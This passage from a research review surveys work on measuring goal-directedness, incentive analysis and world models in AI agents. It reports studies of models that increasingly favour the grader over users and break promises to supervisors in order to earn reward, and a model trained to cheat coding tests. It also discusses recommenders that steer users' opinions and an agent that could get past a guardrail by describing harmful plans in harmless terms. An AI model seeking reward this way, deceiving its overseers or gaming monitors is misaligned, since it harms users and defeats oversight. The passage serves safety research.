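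They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 30 random starting set-ups for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall might have been due to chance. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once.

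The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. A system prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

These results depend on how well the component tests measure ability. If a model makes little effort even when measuring a single block, the method underestimates its ability and so overestimates its goal-directedness. A low score could also have other causes. For example, developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. Everitt and colleagues measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and excluded reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the individual scores are weak evidence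 about current systems.

### A model's map of its world

A model may also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for this inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model was given a complete text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to dense mazes. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and density, with ten attempts at each grid.

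The model chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Up to half of random moves on open floor would also do so, so the 75% figure overstates the key's effect. In a third layout, with two equally short routes, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

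They then trained a probe, a small network that reads information from another network's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal approximately but often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from weak pursuit of the goal.

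Arghal and colleagues have not established that the map they decoded drives the model's choices, for two reasons. First, some mistaken moves will look right by chance on any inaccurate map, and the model's moves as a whole fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Second, when they altered the internal activity directly, behaviour changed only when they did so in all layers at once.

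### Separating the user from the grader

None of these tests shows which of two goals a model has when both would produce the same behaviour, as with the sycophantic model that might want either to please the user or to get reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since run the kind of experiment that the 2023 post proposed for such cases. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested whether models follow their users and developers or the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. The team came from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research.

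Further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, changed what a model believed. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is tracking the grader. The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they use each style.

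Teaching a model only the grader's preference gave ambiguous results, because a model that aims to please users may infer that users share that preference. Teaching it that graders and users have opposing preferences removes this explanation. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt. Their companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that models can treat claims in the prompt as suspect.

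Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader on coding style, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a test of honesty, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time when those beliefs were reversed. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

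They tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of four tests it showed a slight leaning towards the grader in a model trained to please users. It also measured a large change in a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, that model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

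The paper defines reward-seeking as causal sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, but it uses no causal graphs and does not cite the Causal Incentives Working Group's work on agency. In the working group's terms, the experimenters tell the agent that a mechanism has changed, without changing it, and watch whether the policy adapts. The experiment has no counterpart to the link-cutting test. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Separating the two would require convincing a model that approval no longer affects what happens to it.

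The evidence for a trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Evidence about newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit for reward. They also cite its finding that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training.

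### Whether the measurement can be objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of several examples aimed at MEG, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Random behaviour is then as good as the best behaviour, so any mouse might seem to be pursuing the black hole. On the natural reading, however, the example does not refute MEG, because every action gives the same utility and MEG is therefore zero, as it is for any goal that the mouse can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may answer the objection, depending on how the modeller formalises the case. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined here because it divides zero by zero.

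A grid with no cheese is a harder case. MEG is again zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This is fine if zero means only that the goal doesn't help predict behaviour. But a mouse that searched every corner of the empty grid would look very much as if it wanted cheese, and MEG would not measure this because it uses the real grid rather than the grid as the mouse believes it to be. The modeller would have to include the mouse's uncertainty about whether there is any cheese, or find out what it believes, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do with their probe.

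Rajcic and Søgaard's best point is that it's unclear how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The same problem arises in CliffWorld, where the policy that was optimal for four goal squares scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for a narrower one. An intervention can settle a particular case. If someone removed the nearest goal squares and let the agent adapt, an agent with the broad goal would head for the remaining ones. But there is always a finer distinction to test, and no experiment can distinguish two goals if the same actions are optimal for both in every situation anyone can create.

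They also object that MEG treats an agent as if it were alone. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the critics show that the calculations grow rapidly as the number of possible decisions rises. This limits what researchers can compute in practice, but a quantity that takes a lot of computation can still be objective. If the second mouse's policy is known and fixed, the modeller can treat it as part of the environment and compute MEG for the first mouse as usual.

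Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions, which is close to how MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG. For safety testing, they would prefer realistic simulations with many agents, in which observers look for features such as persistence without first defining a goal. But to record persistence, an observer must decide which later actions count as another attempt at the same thing, and so must still choose how finely to describe the goal.

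## Uses for alignment: checking designs and inferring what an agent knows

Before building a system, a developer cannot measure its behaviour but usually knows what it will observe, what it will be able to affect and what will earn it reward. An influence diagram of these facts can show which parts of the world the system would benefit from influencing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a method of incentive analysis in *Agent Incentives*.

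### Reading incentives from a diagram

One example is a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because some suit the user better than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user, without polarising people to make them more emotional and their clicks more predictable.

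An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a way to raise its utility. To test for one, keep the decision that an optimal policy makes, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility given what the agent observes:

E[utility, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[utility]

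Suppose the best policy shows heated posts and gets 60 clicks per hundred. If users saw the same posts but held the opinions that calm posts would have given them, they would click only 50 times. Some of the policy's success therefore comes from changing opinions, and the system has an incentive to change them. If users would still have clicked 60 times, the change in opinions would be a side effect, which the definition does not count.

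Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, whatever the numbers are. If the path exists, some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the diagram does not show whether the actual numbers do, or how strong the incentive is.

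A related criterion shows which variables every optimal policy must respond to. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, so every optimal predictor responds to race even though it never observes it. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. Hiding the school from the predictor removes its incentive to respond to race, but presumably makes its predictions less accurate. In other systems, an incentive to respond is desirable, such as an AI system's incentive to respond to its shutdown button.

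### A recommender that may still steer its users

Everitt and colleagues proposed removing the incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of real clicks. The user's opinions may still change, but no causal path leads from them to the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to show posts that the user would like.

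Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this argument when they added mechanism variables to the diagram. Developers commonly fit such a user model to records of past clicks. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the records would differ, and so would the predictions and the policy the recommender learns. The mechanised causal graph therefore has a chain of arrows, missing from the influence diagram, from the way opinions respond to posts, through the prediction rule, to the recommender's policy.

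For example, suppose the records show that people who saw angry posts on Monday were clicking on many more of them by Friday. A model fitted to those records could predict that a week of angry posts would get many clicks, so the recommender would show the user angry posts all week. Kenton and colleagues say that this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user. This slightly overstates it, because the current user's change of opinion never feeds back into the reward. But the user may be no better off, since the recommender would repeat whatever had changed earlier users' opinions in ways that increased clicks.

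Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the effects of earlier posts. They suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. But the same influence diagram fits both the safe version and the unsafe one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is reliable only if decisions are the only variables whose mechanisms depend on other mechanisms. They think this assumption is often reasonable. It is least reasonable when the reward comes from a model trained on human behaviour, because that model's predictions depend on how people behave.

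### When two parts make one agent

Incentive analysis can also fail because the modeller has overlooked an agent. Kenton and colleagues credit this concern to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who raised it using the example of the actor-critic, a common type of reinforcement learning system. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic's own objective is to minimise the squared gap between predicted and actual reward.

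An actor-critic system as a whole learns to do what brings reward, but a diagram that shows only the critic as an agent misses this. In that diagram, no path runs from the critic's predictions through the state or the reward to their accuracy, so the analysis shows no incentive to influence either.

The experiments for discovering agents would correct the diagram. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 2 for one action and 5 for another, so the actor chooses the second. If an experimenter changes the world so that the second action brings only 1, the critic lowers its prediction and the actor switches. If the experimenter also holds the predictions fixed, the actor keeps choosing the second action. The critic is therefore adapting to the world and the actor to the critic, so the correct game graph has two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate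 ones. However, the criterion for instrumental control incentives covers only a single agent. Kenton and colleagues note that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

They also drew a coarser graph without the critic, in which a single agent chooses an action that affects the state, which in turn affects the reward. The state and the reward both lie on the path from decision to utility in this graph, so the analysis finds the incentives it missed before. But they did not explain why this simplification is legitimate.

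Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the explanation. They regard a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent successfully predicts its behaviour. To test this, they match each variable in a coarse causal model to a separate set of variables in a detailed one, and may leave some detailed variables out. They then specify how to translate values and interventions from the detailed model to the coarse one. The coarse model is valid if two routes always lead to the same probabilities:

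1. Intervene in the detailed model, then translate the outcome.
2. Translate the intervention, then carry it out in the coarse model.

The group is an agent if, in a valid coarse model, its variable responds to changes in the other mechanisms as a rational agent with some goal would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the graph representing the actor-critic as one agent is valid, and that this agent pursues the actual reward, although neither the actor nor the critic does so on its own.

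They also prove that a group cannot form an agent that adapts if every intervention in the coarse model corresponds to one in the detailed model, the mechanism of each part in the group stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and the coarse model does not merge any of the observations on which the group acts. The last condition is needed because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look adaptive. For example, a heater that always comes on below 15 degrees would seem to follow different rules in winter and spring if the modeller recorded only whether the temperature was below 20.

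This theorem is little reassurance about groups of AI agents, because their members usually do adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example and call for a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge.

The researchers also tried a looser, quantitative version of the test on a simulation in which 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the change.

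| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the effect of their vote on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

It makes sense that a country ruled by a randomly chosen citizen is hard to predict as a single agent. The successes are weaker evidence of agency than they look, because a flexible enough neural network might do well even if the countries did not behave much like agents. The network learned to translate citizens' preferences into national goals, and in this model some set of national goals fits any combination of pollution levels.

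### What an adaptable agent must know

All these analyses require a known causal graph. The graph is easy enough to know for a reward that developers designed themselves, but hard to know for the world in which a general-purpose agent acts. In principle, a capable agent could supply the missing knowledge, because adaptation requires a causal model. MacDermott and colleagues had promised a proof of this requirement, and *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provided it.

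The agent makes one decision in an environment of many variables. An experimenter can fix a variable, shift its values or choose randomly between several such changes. The agent knows what the change is but gets no practice in the new conditions. A doctor is in this position after moving to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has low regret after every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact when regret is zero. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

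The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose Mr Jones takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, and an experimenter wants to know how often it rains on ordinary days. She tells him that she will make it rain on a randomly chosen fraction m of days and leave the rest alone. If the ordinary chance of rain is r, the new chance is m + (1 − m)r. If he starts to take the umbrella when m passes 2/7, then 2/7 + (5/7)r = 1/2, so r = 0.3. She can look for causes in the same way. If lowering the air pressure moves the switching point, but pushing down the needle of his barometer does not, then pressure affects the rain and the needle doesn't.

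The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment that determines the agent's utility, which is an awkward restriction for a theory of agency. It covers deciding whether to take an umbrella or making a medical prediction, but not Mr Jones's decision about his sprinkler. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

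Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped this restriction and varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. They assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, in which it can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, including goals of the form "do this or that". For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An experimenter who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

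√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a mouse on ice slips a quarter of the time, and its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. The error in the estimated chance of slipping is at most 0.06 if the mouse can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.02 if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps.

To get the estimate, the experimenter offers the mouse a choice of two goals. One is to start by going left and then slip at most k times in its next 20 attempts to go right. The other is to start by going right and then slip more than k times in those attempts. The mouse can't control its slips, so it can only pick the likelier goal, and its first move reveals which one it picked. The chance of at most four slips is 41%, and the chance of at most five is 62%. A perfect mouse therefore switches goals as k goes from 4 to 5, and the experimenter can infer that it slips about 5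 times in 20, or 25% of the time.

The argument requires longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, we can infer nothing about these probabilities from its policy, because the same policy can be optimal whatever they are.

They also tested a simplified version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the accuracy of the recovered model. Even so, as the agent learned to handle longer goals, the model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

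The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption for failure rates δ below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two goals, and its choice would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, or even none of it. This extension is modest, because wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue the proof's goals once the agent has picked one. The agent still needs to know the true probabilities to pick, because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow success counted for less.

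These methods are attractive for inspecting real systems mainly because they need no access to a system's internal workings, and because the recovered model improves as the agent becomes more capable. Richens and colleagues hope that such models could help people check the plans of an agent that understands its environment better than they do. But the open world has far too many states for anyone to question an agent about each transition. The method also estimates the probabilities of rare events poorly, and these events matter most for safety. If an action causes a disaster once in a thousand times, the error bound for the 90% agent is 0.0015 even with goals of 1,001 steps, which is larger than the 0.001 probability being estimated.

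An agent may also have this information without using it. MacDermott and colleagues expected the result to connect an agent's behaviour with its internal representation, but the theorems show only that the policy encodes a model, which an enormous table of memorised answers would also do. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the agent plans with the model, or what it knows in any deeper sense. The method relies on the agent pursuing whatever goal it receives, so a system that deliberately chose the less likely option would lead the experimenter to infer a false model.

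### Systems that are only partly goal-directed

The theorems show that broad competence requires knowledge of the world, but they don't show that knowledge requires goals. They are therefore compatible with the 2023 post's proposal to avoid building coherent, self-preserving agents. Bengio, Cohen, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) take the idea further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they propose a system with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI.

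Scientist AI would have one component that produces theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty to avoid overconfident predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could speed up scientific research, including AI safety research, and serve as a guardrail against AI agents that people build despite the risks.

The main objection is that such a system would be easy to turn into an agent, and developers have strong reasons to do so. Richens and Everitt prove that a good causal model is enough to find good policies for any goal that depends on the model's variables. Little else is needed to make an agent. In an actor-critic system, for example, the critic only makes predictions and the actor only follows them, but together they pursue reward. So even if an oracle is designed safely, someone could still attach it to a program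 that carries out whichever plan the oracle rates highest.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is a partial answer, because it accepts that other people will build agents, but incentive analysis suggests a problem. If an agent earns reward only for plans the guardrail approves, the guardrail's verdict lies on the causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. The agent may therefore have an incentive to influence the verdict, for instance by describing a harmful plan in harmless terms. Developers could remove that path by keeping the verdict out of the training reward, although an agent that learns while in use might still discover which descriptions get approved.
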